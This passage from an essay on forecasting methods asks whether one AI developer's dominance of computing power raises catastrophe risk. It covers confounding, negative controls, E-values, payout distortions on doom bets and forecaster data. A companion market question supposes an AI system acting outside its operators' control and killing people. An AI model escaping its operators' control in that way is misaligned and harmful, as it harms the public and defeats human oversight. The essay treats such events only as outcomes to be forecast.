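### Whether an accident came first

Concentration could also follow from an AI accident that frightened a government into nationalising the industry. A companion market could test for this by asking:

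> Will an AI system acting outside its operators' control cause at least 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029?

A fixed window lets traders use the same question in both branches. If the question were whether such an incident will happen before any developer passes 50%, there would be no date to compare the incident with in the branch where no developer ever does.

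Suppose the incident contract trades at 16 cents given C and 6 cents given not-C. If an incident makes K 25 points more likely in either branch, this channel alone would add 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points to the gap. The contribution would be negative if an incident made K less likely, for example by scaring governments into regulating AI properly.

The 2.5 points can't simply be added to the 7.6 from fast growth, because fast growth may cause incidents. Adjusting for both would require the price of K in all eight combinations of C, fast growth and an incident.

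If the window ended in 2029, it would miss an incident in 2030 that leads to nationalisation in 2031. If it ran until the end of 2031, it would catch that case but might also include accidents caused by a developer that already controlled most of the world's computing power. In the branch with C, the market on routes could help if it included a question on whether a government takeover came before or after the first serious incident. If the takeover came first, fear of another incident can't have been the reason for it.

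### An outcome that concentration can't change

Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment without the key ingredient. If the effect still appears, something else must be producing it. Epidemiologists have adapted this idea as the "negative control". Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, explain that an outcome can serve as one only if the suspected cause has no effect on it and it shares the sources of bias that worry the researcher.

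For C, that means an outcome that fast capability growth would affect but that a developer's share at the end of 2031 could not. One candidate is the number of translators in 2030:

> Will official figures for 2030 count fewer than half as many working translators in the United States as the figures for 2026?

Suppose such a fall has a 60% chance if growth is fast and a 10% chance otherwise. The price would be 45 cents given C (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10) and 20 cents given not-C (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10). All these numbers are invented. A share measured at the end of 2031 can't have caused job losses in 2030, so the 25-cent gap must come from selection. Officials who had never thought of F would learn from the gap that worlds with C differ from the others in some way they hadn't accounted for.

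They couldn't subtract the 25 points from the gap for K, because growth affects translators' jobs and catastrophes by different amounts. Bots and colleagues describe methods that do use negative controls to correct an estimate. One method combines an outcome that the suspected cause can't affect with a second variable that can't affect the outcome of interest. These methods need stronger assumptions about how the hidden cause works, and nobody has data to check those assumptions for AI catastrophe.

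A gap of zero would be less informative. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) treats it only as a lack of evidence for hidden common causes. International tension might raise the risk of catastrophe without affecting translators, and this market would then miss it. Two biases could also cancel each other out. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's weaknesses, describes the opposite error, in which a negative control shows a bias that doesn't affect the main comparison. For example, a developer that was already close to dominance in 2029 might sell translation software cheaply to drive out rivals. Translators would then lose jobs because of the process that led to C, even at the same speed of growth.

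Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as no association. For example, a sponsor could announce before trading starts that it will ignore any gap below three points. The sponsor should also explain why it thinks the control shares the bias it is looking for. In a review they cite of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% gave such reasons.

One practical advantage of the translator market is that it would settle in early 2032, when traders in the market on K might still have years to wait.

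### When adjustment makes things worse

Adding more companion markets can make the estimate less accurate, most clearly when they adjust for something that concentration causes. For example, pooling the world's computing power in one company might speed up AI research. If faster research is dangerous, that danger is part of the harm concentration does, and adjusting for research speed would remove it from the estimate.

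Suppose chance alone determines C. A dominant developer raises the probability of fast growth over 2032 to 2034 from 30% to 60%. K is 20% likely after fast growth and 5% likely otherwise, whether or not one developer dominates. (These numbers are also invented and are separate from the running example.) The true risk is 14% with C and 9.5% without it, so C raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points. But someone who held growth fixed would find no difference at either speed and conclude that concentration was harmless. Cinelli and colleagues point out that adjusting for a consequence of an intermediate step like growth also removes part of the effect. One such consequence here would be the number of new models released in 2034.

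In the running example, F covers 2027 to 2029 to avoid this, which works for estimating the effect of a developer's share at the end of 2031. But the same companion market can be wrong for a government deciding in 2026 whether to merge its AI companies. The merger could speed up growth in 2028, and adjusting for F would then hide some of the merger's effect.

A subtler error is to adjust for something that two separate causes can produce. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on. Looking only at mornings with wet grass therefore creates a link between them. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) analyses this problem in studies where the thing adjusted for happens before the suspected cause.

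An official inquiry into AI in 2030 could play the same role. Suppose companies lobby heavily for permission to merge in half of all worlds, AI systems cause a series of near-accidents in half, and the two are independent. Either one leads to an inquiry. Lobbying raises the chance of C from 10% to 70%. K is 15% likely after near-accidents and 5% likely otherwise, and C has no effect on it. In this example, K is 10% likely with or without C, so the unadjusted gap is zero, as it should be.

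Suppose a sponsor adjusts for the inquiry because it happened before C and looks relevant. Among worlds with an inquiry, K is 10.3% likely with C and 13% likely without C. This is because C suggests that lobbying caused the inquiry, so a near-accident is less likely to have happened. Among worlds without an inquiry, K is 5% likely with or without C. Averaging over the 75% of worlds with an inquiry and the 25% without gives an effect of −2 percentage points, so a harmless form of concentration appears to protect people.

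This kind of error may not matter much in practice. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* cites earlier calculations and simulations in which it tended to be small, although *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) describes its importance as still under debate. In the invented case, either cause automatically triggers an inquiry. Even with this unusually strong link, the error is much smaller than the 7.6 points that F contributed to the original gap. If a sponsor can't tell whether an event before C is a common cause or only a common effect, leaving out a strong common cause is probably the more serious mistake.

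Cinelli and colleagues also warn against adjusting for something that influences only the condition. For example, a court might block a merger over a filing error, which has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Holding the ruling fixed removes some of the harmless variation in the condition, so hidden common causes account for more of the remaining variation. In simple linear models, this magnifies any bias those causes produce.

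No set of prices can show whether a factor is a common cause, a consequence, or a common effect. Someone who understands how AI development works has to decide which of the traders' probabilities to use.

### Too many markets for too few traders

Each extra yes-or-no channel doubles the number of combinations. With one channel, the adjustment needs five prices: four for K and one for the channel. Five channels need 95 prices, and ten need 3,071. With called-off bets, five channels would require 64 separate prices for K, and the exchange would cancel the bets behind all but one of them.

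*Prediction Markets are Confounded* considers the method impractical partly because traders would have little to gain from markets that the exchange will almost certainly cancel. One commenter, who has published on causal inference, replied that the number of calculations could stay manageable if most causes influence only a few others. The exchange could also collect ordinary probabilities from traders and leave the causal calculation to someone else. But he admitted that he didn't know how to get exactly the probabilities this calculation requires from a market.

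An automated market maker like Hanson's could display all 64 prices for K, but traders wouldn't have an opinion about each one. Few people could say how dangerous a dominant developer would be if growth were slow, tension high and the government competent, with no serious accident and no treaty. The displayed prices would mostly reflect the assumptions the designers had used where traders had no opinion.

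The other worry raised in the post is that people will disagree about which causes belong on the list, or change their minds while the market is open. Disagreement is manageable because the contracts mention only events, so two officials with different lists can use the same prices in different calculations. A cause that nobody thought of until 2030 is harder to deal with. The exchange could open a market on it then, but if the relevant events took place in 2028, their outcome would already be known, and nobody would have priced them beforehand.

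### How strong a missing cause would have to be

Even a long list could leave something out. Epidemiologists have the same problem with studies that can't measure everything, and VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple way to judge how much it might matter. Their E-value is the smallest strength that a hidden common cause would need in order to explain away an observed association completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

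E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the running example, K is 11.8% likely with C and 6.4% likely without it, a ratio of 1.84. The E-value is 1.84 + √(1.84 × 0.84), or about 3.1.

A hidden cause of that strength would be 3.1 times as common in worlds with C as in worlds without it, and would make K 3.1 times as likely. If one of these ratios were lower, the other would have to be higher. A hidden cause that made K eight times as likely would have to be only 2.1 times as common in worlds with C.

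F is more than strong enough. It is 3.5 times as common in worlds with C (70% against 20%), and with a dominant developer it makes K eight times as likely (16% against 2%). VanderWeele and Ding give a formula for the largest factor by which such a cause could inflate a risk ratio:

3.5 × 8 / (3.5 + 8 − 1) = 2.67.

Dividing 1.84 by 2.67 gives 0.69, so F could turn an apparent increase in risk into a reduction of up to 31%. The actual ratio after adjustment is 7.6/9.8, or 0.78.

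A hidden cause as strong as the E-value could explain the whole gap, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. At exactly 3.1, the cause would have to be present in every world with C and in about a third of the others to explain the whole gap. If it were present in 30% of worlds with C and just under 10% of the others, it would produce a ratio of only 1.35. VanderWeele and Ding note that rare causes introduce less bias, and that the E-value doesn't cover other problems such as measurement error.

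Whether 3.1 is reassuring depends on what else could plausibly be that strong. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those fed only breast milk. The E-value is 7.2, so smoking by mothers could explain the result only if it had very strong links to both feeding and infant deaths. The E-value for an association between breastfeeding and lower rates of childhood leukaemia is 1.8, so much weaker links could explain that association.

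*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to name the causes they might have missed and to compare the E-value with the strength of the causes they have measured. For AI, the comparison would use companion markets. In the running example, F alone exceeds the threshold, so the 5.4-point gap is poor evidence that concentration is dangerous.

The adjusted result is even easier to overturn. Its ratio is below 1, so the formula uses the inverse, 1.29, and gives an E-value of 1.9. Governments that regulate AI badly could account for the whole apparent benefit of concentration if they were 1.9 times as common in worlds without a dominant developer and made K 1.9 times as likely at any given speed of growth. A difference of this size is quite plausible if Forethought is right that a centralised project needs a competent government to turn out well.

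### Betting on something nobody can measure directly

Dynomight objected to the four markets on the chief executive partly because the answer depends on how the organiser defines a recession. The definition of fast growth matters just as much. Suppose the public test is a poor guide to real capabilities, so the question on F settles incorrectly, at random, in one world in 20. The adjusted effect in the running example shrinks from −2.2 points to −0.4. If the question settles incorrectly in one world in ten, the effect becomes +1.1, and concentration appears dangerous again. These errors group together worlds with different speeds of growth, so part of the original selection remains.

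*Latent variables for prediction markets*, a post by LessWrong user tailcalled, proposes a type of market that could reduce this problem. Nobody observes a latent variable directly, but several measurable indicators reflect it. The post's main example is the date when AI will be better than people at writing software. Traders could bet on when AI wins a programming competition, when it beats the best humans on a benchmark, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson declares on his blog that it has overtaken people, and when the number of software engineers falls by half.

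Separate markets on those four events wouldn't show how closely the events are linked. If the expected dates were five years apart, traders might think the events would happen in order at those intervals, or that they could happen in almost any order. A latent-variable market would let traders bet on the link. Someone who knew about loopholes in the benchmark could bet that it was a weak sign of real ability. A researcher with a new training method could bet on the underlying ability without knowing anything about the benchmark.

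The exchange never has to determine that ability. In the version that tailcalled programmed, each indicator becomes more likely as the underlying quantity rises, and traders earn money if their changes to the model raise the probability it gives to the indicators' actual results. Ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,023 independent joint probabilities, but the model needs only 20 numbers: a probability for each indicator and the strength of its link to the underlying quantity. The model should have at least three indicators, because if there are only two and they disagree, there is no way to tell which is the better guide.

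For F, the indicators might be a test of software skills, a test of scientific research, and a survey of companies that use AI. If each is wrong in one world in ten, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of worlds. The adjusted effect in the running example is then −1.1 points, which has the correct sign but is half the correct size. If the three indicators depended on the same flawed test, the vote would be no better than that test alone.

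The condition could be a latent variable too. The post's example is a market conditional on China declaring war on Taiwan, which could miss a real war, since Putin never declared war on Ukraine. A market on AI concentration could similarly miss a developer that owns 45% of the world's computing power and rents enough of the rest to dominate in practice. But the indicators would have to be chosen with care. If traders measured growth partly by its speed after 2031, the latent variable would include some of C's own effects, and adjusting for it would hide them.

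No platform had adopted the idea when tailcalled wrote the post, and tailcalled offered free advice and up to $10,000 to help get it built. A reviewer liked the idea but pointed out that such markets would take more effort to bet on, when many of Metaculus' duller questions already attract only a few dozen forecasts. Tailcalled later became less enthusiastic for a different reason, suspecting that people need a way to trace outcomes back to their causes more than they need better predictions.

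## Why prices on catastrophe can misstate beliefs

Lotteries and companion markets help only if each price matches what traders believe. Prices on catastrophes may not match, because anyone who bets on a disaster has to collect her winnings after it happens.

A contract on human extinction never pays its buyer, who loses her stake if humanity survives and has nobody left to pay her if it doesn't. A trader who plans to hold the contract to the end should therefore not buy it at any price above zero, even if she thinks extinction is 90% likely. Another trader might still buy at 2 cents, hoping to sell at 5 cents to someone more frightened, but she would then be betting on other traders' opinions.

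### What money is worth afterwards

Most traders would survive K, the running example's catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the exchange might even pay them. But their winnings could buy much less than before. Let m be the value of a dollar after K, as a fraction of its value if K doesn't happen. Suppose a trader puts the probability of K given C at p and can buy a called-off contract at a price of x. If K happens, she gains 1 − x dollars, each worth only m. If C holds without K, she loses x. She breaks even when

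p × m × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × x,

which gives

x = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

If money keeps its value (m = 1), the price equals p. If m is 0.1, which is also an invented number, the price of K given C falls from 11.8 cents to about 1.3, and the price of K given not-C falls from 6.4 cents to about 0.7. The gap between the two prices shrinks from 5.4 cents to 0.6.

An official would need to know m to work out the traders' beliefs from the price, but nobody knows m, and the answer depends heavily on it. A price of 1.3 cents implies a belief of 2.6% if m is 0.5, and 57% if m is 0.01. The value of m could also be above 1. A survivor who had lost her savings but could still buy things might value an extra dollar twice as much as before, making m equal to 2, and a belief of 11.8% would then produce a price of 21 cents.

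The ratio of the odds survives better than the prices do. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and rearranging the formula gives

x / (1 − x) = m × p / (1 − p).

If m is the same in both branches, it cancels when we divide one branch's odds by the other's. In the running example, the ratio is 1.96 for both the true beliefs and the distorted prices. An official could therefore learn that traders think the odds of K are about twice as high with C as without it, but not how high they are in either case. She would need prices quoted in fractions of a cent, since 1.3 cents and 0.7 cents both round to 1.

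But m may well differ between the branches. After a catastrophe with a dominant developer, that developer might control most of the remaining economy, and ordinary savings might be worth little. If m were 0.05 with C and 0.1 without it, both contracts would cost about 0.7 cents and the odds ratio would drop to 0.98, so the apparent link between concentration and catastrophe would vanish. However, m could also be higher with C. It compares the value of money after K with its value without K, so a dominant developer that made everyone rich in a world without K would raise m by making a dollar less valuable there.

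### Years of waiting

Traders in long-running markets also give up what their money could have earned elsewhere. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60. She expects to make 10 cents whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, the same 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year would earn slightly more at much less risk.

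When a price is low, the wait deters sellers more than buyers. Someone who sells K given C at 11.8 cents has to deposit the other 88.2 cents. Even if she is certain that K will never happen, she can earn at most 13.4% on her deposit. Over 14 years that is less than 1% a year, so a price that is low but still too high may never come down.

The economist Werner Antweiler showed in 2012 that long waits push prices towards 50% for this reason. For K, this works against the effect of a low m, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 Intrade markets and found the same bias, with contracts on unlikely events overpriced when the events were far off.

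Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. These changes are too recent to show how interest affects markets that last for years, so Maresca simulated the effect with language models as traders. Each market settled in either four days or two years, with or without interest, and the traders had the same information in every case. Without interest, the longer wait cut the share of wealth they put into the market from 74.9% to 16.9%. Interest raised that share to 61.6% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy caused by the longer wait.

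The bias in the simulated prices was 0.72 percentage points. Antweiler's model, extended to this case, would predict about 6, and Page and Clemen found between 4.7 and 10.9. The problem may be smaller than economists thought, or language models may be more disciplined traders than people. The two-year wait is also short compared with the wait for K, and interest does not correct for m.

Low participation matters because a few traders seem to be responsible for most of a market's accuracy. Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that roughly 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer, according to a Jerusalem Post report on their working paper. If those few stay away from a market on K, many other traders may not make up for them.

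Play money removes the cost of tying up savings, and it has a reasonable record. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) reviews earlier studies and reports no difference in accuracy between real and play money on politics and sport, though real money did slightly better in one wider comparison. But all those markets could pay their winners. On Manifold, the creator of an extinction market can only ever declare "no", so someone who bets on extinction gives up mana to express a view. The price is closer to an opinion poll that gives more weight to people who have more mana or care less about losing it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes how a question's creator also has unusual influence, since she chooses the opening probability, may trade, and declares the result.

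These distortions are separate from selection. If a coin toss settled C, selection would disappear and traders would put the probabilities at 7.6% and 9.8%, but with m at 0.1 the prices would still be 0.8 and 1.1 cents. If the exchange instead paid winners in something that kept its value, the prices would return to 11.8 and 6.4 cents, and selection would make concentration look dangerous again.

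### Betting on an earlier event

A market can avoid the payout problem by pricing an earlier, less damaging event, such as an AI accident that kills at least 1,000 people by the end of 2034. Traders can make ordinary called-off bets on this event in each branch, so the market can be conditional. But it is hard to infer the probability of K from the probability of the accident.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an accident is 20% likely with C and 30% likely without it, and that K never happens without one. A dominant developer's accidents might be harder to contain. If 59% of them led to K, compared with 21% of accidents in the other branch, K would be 11.8% likely with C and 6.3% likely without it. The market would still make concentration look safer, because its prices reflect only how likely an accident is. No trader can collect full-value winnings for correctly estimating how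 often accidents lead to K.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" as one reason existential risk is hard to forecast in tournaments. A sponsor could run markets on several kinds of accident, but someone would still have to judge how each relates to K.

### Paying the pessimist first

Another solution is to pay the pessimist before the catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

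A pessimist can receive A now and owe B only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Ignoring interest, she breaks even when A = (1 − p) × B. The formula doesn't contain m because she has nothing to collect afterwards, but she does have to spend the money while it is still useful.

Interest makes the terms of such a bet weaker evidence of a pessimist's beliefs. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to borrowing at about 5.5% a year. Someone who discounted future money by 2% a year would accept only if they put the chance of doom at 35% or more, but someone who discounted it by 5.5% would accept without expecting doom at all. A pessimist who could get a cheaper loan from a bank should take that instead.

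The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay him. If she sets the money aside as security, she gains nothing from having it early, and if she spends it, she may not be able to repay him. These bets therefore suit small sums between people with reputations to protect.

An up-front bet can be conditional on C. The optimist would pay now, and if C failed at the end of 2031, the pessimist would return his money with ordinary interest. If C held, she would owe the larger sum at the end of 2040 unless K had happened. With the running example's invented probabilities, and ignoring interest, such a promise to repay $100 would be worth $88.20 now if C held and $93.60 if it did not. A difference of 0.4 percentage points in the annual interest rate would offset that gap over 14 years, so the bet conditional on C and the bet conditional on its absence would need the same terms. Selection would distort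 the comparison just as it does in a market.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

An up-front bet on catastrophe is a loan that the borrower expects to spend before the catastrophe happens. Anyone who expects catastrophe has a reason to want such loans, and so does anyone who expects AI to make them rich, because the repayments would matter little to them. If many people held either expectation, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise.

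Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) Economists often approximate the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, as

r = ρ + δ + γ × g.

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is their yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, growth of 30% a year would add 30 percentage points to the real interest rate. Real rates on long-term bonds were far lower, so the three concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years.

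Investors may not have thought about the risk of catastrophe, and those who have may be unable to correct bond prices. An investor who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but she profits only if other investors come to share her view while money is still useful. She is in much the same position as a trader who buys an extinction contract hoping to resell it.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. People who expect AI to take their jobs, or who are merely unsure how the economy will turn out, might save more, which would lower rates. In a 2025 working paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields tended to fall. In a simple model, that could mean that investors expected slower growth, had become less worried about extinction, or had become less hopeful of abundance, but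 the yields can't distinguish between these explanations.

Interest rates are also too imprecise a measure for the running example. A probability of 8.56% over nine years is about 1% a year. If K killed a tenth of humanity, each person's own risk of dying would be about 0.1% a year, and rates would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide that. Interest rates also can't be used to estimate a conditional probability, because there are no bonds that the issuer cancels if one developer fails to dominate. Researchers could watch how yields moved when a court approved an AI merger, but investors might also learn something from the ruling about the government or the state of the technology.

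### Scoring forecasts without waiting

People's stated probabilities can be as accurate as market prices. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* describes an experiment in which people trading on geopolitical events first had to report how likely they thought each event was. When the researchers combined these reports using tested methods, the resulting forecasts were at least as accurate as the market prices. Combining the reports with the prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

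However, a score that arrives after a catastrophe has the same weakness as a cash prize. Suppose a forecaster reports q, earns a logarithmic score, and values a point after K at a fraction m of its usual worth. She wants to maximise

p × m × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q),

and the best q is pm / (pm + 1 − p), the same as the distorted price. For extinction, where m is zero, she does best by reporting the lowest number the site accepts. A platform can ask for honest forecasts on such questions, but it can't reward them.

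Reciprocal scoring pays people before the outcome is known. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue that if everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

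Honest forecasting isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone expected everyone else to write zero, writing zero would win. The argument for honesty requires at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious, and a shared belief that careful work leads to the same answer. Forecasters might also hold back information that they think the other group lacks. Large groups reduce this temptation. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Even with large groups, friends in opposite groups could collude.

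Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, less than a month ahead. They scored one group against the real outcomes and another against the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A third group knew that accuracy would not affect its pay. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Reciprocal scoring therefore did about as well as ordinary scoring, though slightly worse when the researchers also counted forecasts of the high and low ends of each range. But the subjects were familiar, and participants could look up recent figures.

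The second test, in the summer of 2020, came closer to a policy question. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly (correlation 0.83), which is some evidence of consistency, but both could read the same news and models. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual toll was about 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single measure, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Of 19 forecasters who answered a survey, seven admitted that they sometimes didn't report exactly what they believed.

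Reciprocal scoring can handle conditional questions better than a market can. The organiser doesn't have to wait to see whether C happens, so she can reward both the forecasts that assume C and those that assume not-C. She can also ask directly about an intervention. To avoid the selection problem, Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if the government introduced each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

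For AI, the organiser could ask how likely K would be if one developer gained control of more than half of the world's AI computing power tomorrow, and how likely it would be if every developer were kept below half. Forecasters who shared the running example's beliefs and followed the instructions would leave selection out of both answers. However, the question would no longer be about the end of 2031. To answer it for that date, forecasters would have to imagine how AI might develop in the meantime and average over the possibilities.

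Experts' deep disagreement about AI risk is a worse problem. Suppose the other group's five members put the risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 30% and 60%. A forecaster who believes 30% but knows the group well should report 3%, the median. Good track records on short-term questions don't show which of the five is right. Two groups could therefore agree closely on a number that many of their members think is far too low.

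### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market pays traders according to a later price or forecast in the same market. In the simplest version, the organiser closes trading at a time nobody knows in advance and pays according to the last price. Traders might then try only to guess what other traders will guess. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suggest that traders would instead answer the question itself, since its content is the one thing they can all see. They compare this with the stock market, where buyers pay attention to a company's profits even though no event ever reveals the "correct" share price.

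Half of the markets in their experiment settled on real events and half were self-resolving. Trading looked much the same in both, but the experiment had only six participants, far too few to establish anything. A later experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, also supported the idea.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares such a market to a bubble. It also discounts the apparent success of a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The traders had expected to be paid on the real results, but the organisers paid them on the final prices because the replications took too long.

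Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version with better incentives. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and report their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)),

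where q₀ is the forecast she found, q is the one she left, and r is the final forecast. If she raises the forecast from 10% to 20% and the last person reports 25%, she earns about 0.085 points, or $8.50 at $100 a point. If the last person reports 10%, she loses $3.67.

The gap between a forecaster and the last person, whose forecast settles her payment, is meant to discourage her from exaggerating. If the next person's forecast settled it instead, she could gain by exaggerating, because the next person would partly believe her. With enough independent information arriving in between, her exaggeration would have little effect on the last forecast. People also can't earn anything by all repeating the same number, because none of them would have changed the forecast.

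The proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) concludes that the design isn't truthful without this assumption, which is hard to defend for AI risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, but expects the last participant to be a sceptic, has an incentive to move the forecast towards the sceptic's view.

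Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on real people, but more recent work has mostly proposed further designs. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a market in which participants discuss the question in a chat and trade with play money. A random draw then picks the winning side, and each side's chance of winning equals its final price. The paper argues that people would share what they know and trade as if the truth would settle the market, but its evidence comes from a conventional prediction market. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting traders submit evidence as well as bets, which could at least show officials why a forecast had moved.

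Like reciprocal scoring, a self-resolving market could pay within days for forecasts of what would happen with and without an intervention. But the last person's forecast determines what nearly everyone else earns, and she gets a flat fee whatever she reports. A developer seeking approval for a merger could gain far more than that fee by sending in employees who all report that dominance is safe.

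## What forecasters have said about AI concentration and catastrophe

Forecasting sites host questions on whether a single developer, system or government will end up controlling AI, and on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Most questions cover only one of these subjects. Some have so few participants that one person could change the forecast substantially.

### One system, one owner or one government

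A "singleton" is a single decision-maker with no serious rival, and transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) gives "a multipolar world" as the alternative and is due to resolve in 2050. In October 2024, the forecast was 50%, from 54 forecasters, and the middle half of their answers ran from 17% to 74%. By November 2025, it had fallen to 33%, with 59 forecasters. Five newcomers could account for much of the drop, because the site gives recent forecasts more weight.

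The Manifold market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* was at 64% in December 2025, with only 18 traders. It resolves yes only if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. The market runs until 2300, and its creator will settle it by personal judgement.

The two numbers are hard to compare because the Manifold question allows 250 more years for the event to happen and is about the number of AI systems. A world government that used many different systems could be a singleton but would not meet the Manifold question's condition. Neither number is an estimate of C, which concerns one developer's share of computing power.

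Nationalisation is one route to C. In September 2025, Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which had nine traders, gave a 47% chance of "hard" nationalisation of at least one frontier AI company by January 1, 2030, and a 78% chance of "soft" nationalisation. Hard nationalisation means that the US government takes a majority of the shares and votes, or otherwise controls the company comprehensively. A permanent government liaison with broad oversight, plus a duty to follow stricter cybersecurity rules than the rest of industry, would be enough for soft nationalisation.

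Traders put the chance of hard nationalisation at 21% for OpenAI, 25% for Anthropic, 19% for Google DeepMind, 30% for xAI and 39% for any other frontier firm. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80%, far above the market's 47%, so traders seem to expect nationalisations to happen together. If at least one happens, the prices imply an average of almost three yes answers out of five (1.34, the sum of the five probabilities, divided by 0.47). This matters for C because nationalising one company would leave its rivals independent, while nationalising several would put their computing power under one owner. However, the market had nine traders using play money, and they may not have checked that their prices were consistent.

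The broadest question is also the most thinly traded. In March 2026, Manifold's *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power or wealth* stood at 50% for 2027 and 69% for 2030. It had one trader, so the 50% may just be the opening price.

### Catastrophe in three steps

Metaculus has many more forecasters on catastrophe and addresses it through a chain of questions. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), covers a fall from any cause within any five-year period. In September 2025 the forecast from 394 forecasters was 35%, with the middle half of their answers between 15% and 67%.

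The next question, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will "be due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode." In August 2025, 410 forecasters put the chance at 28%. A later question, also called Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), is whether an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will cut the population by at least 95%. In December 2024, 241 forecasters put that chance at 45%, but the forecast had fallen to 25% by September 2025.

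Multiplying the first two forecasts gives a 9.8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Multiplying that by the third gives a 2.5% chance of near-extinction, or 4.4% with the older figure. These products are rough, partly because each question has different forecasters, as a commenter pointed out on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post about the series. Another commenter noted that more than one catastrophe could happen this century, such as a nuclear conflict in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060, so the chances of the different causes need not add up to the total.

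In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, ran a tournament on existential risks. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median domain expert gave 12%. The median estimates for 2050, which is closer to the date in the running example, were 0.73% and 5%.

Another pair of questions uses five possible futures that Scott Aaronson described. In the worst, "Paperclipalypse", AI causes human extinction or something similar. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) put it at 18.1% in February 2025, with 220 forecasters. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* put it at 7% in December 2025, with 77 traders, although Manifold's question runs until 2150 and Metaculus' until 2050. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction,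 so Manifold's price may be too low. But the two groups also disagree about a world in which AI systems act as "benevolent gods", with Manifold at 38% and Metaculus at 19.9%. None of the five worlds is defined by how many developers control AI.

The 33% forecast for a singleton and the 9.8% forecast for an AI catastrophe aren't enough to tell whether a singleton would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, even if the dates, definitions and forecasters all matched. If every catastrophe happened in a world with a singleton, the risk in such worlds would be 9.8/33, or about 30%, and the risk in other worlds would be zero. If every catastrophe happened in a world without one, the risk would be zero with a singleton and 9.8/67, or about 15%, without. The branch gap, which is the risk with a singleton minus the risk without one, could therefore be anywhere from +30 to −15 percentage points. Narrowing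 that range requires asking the same people about both events together.

### What an answer is worth

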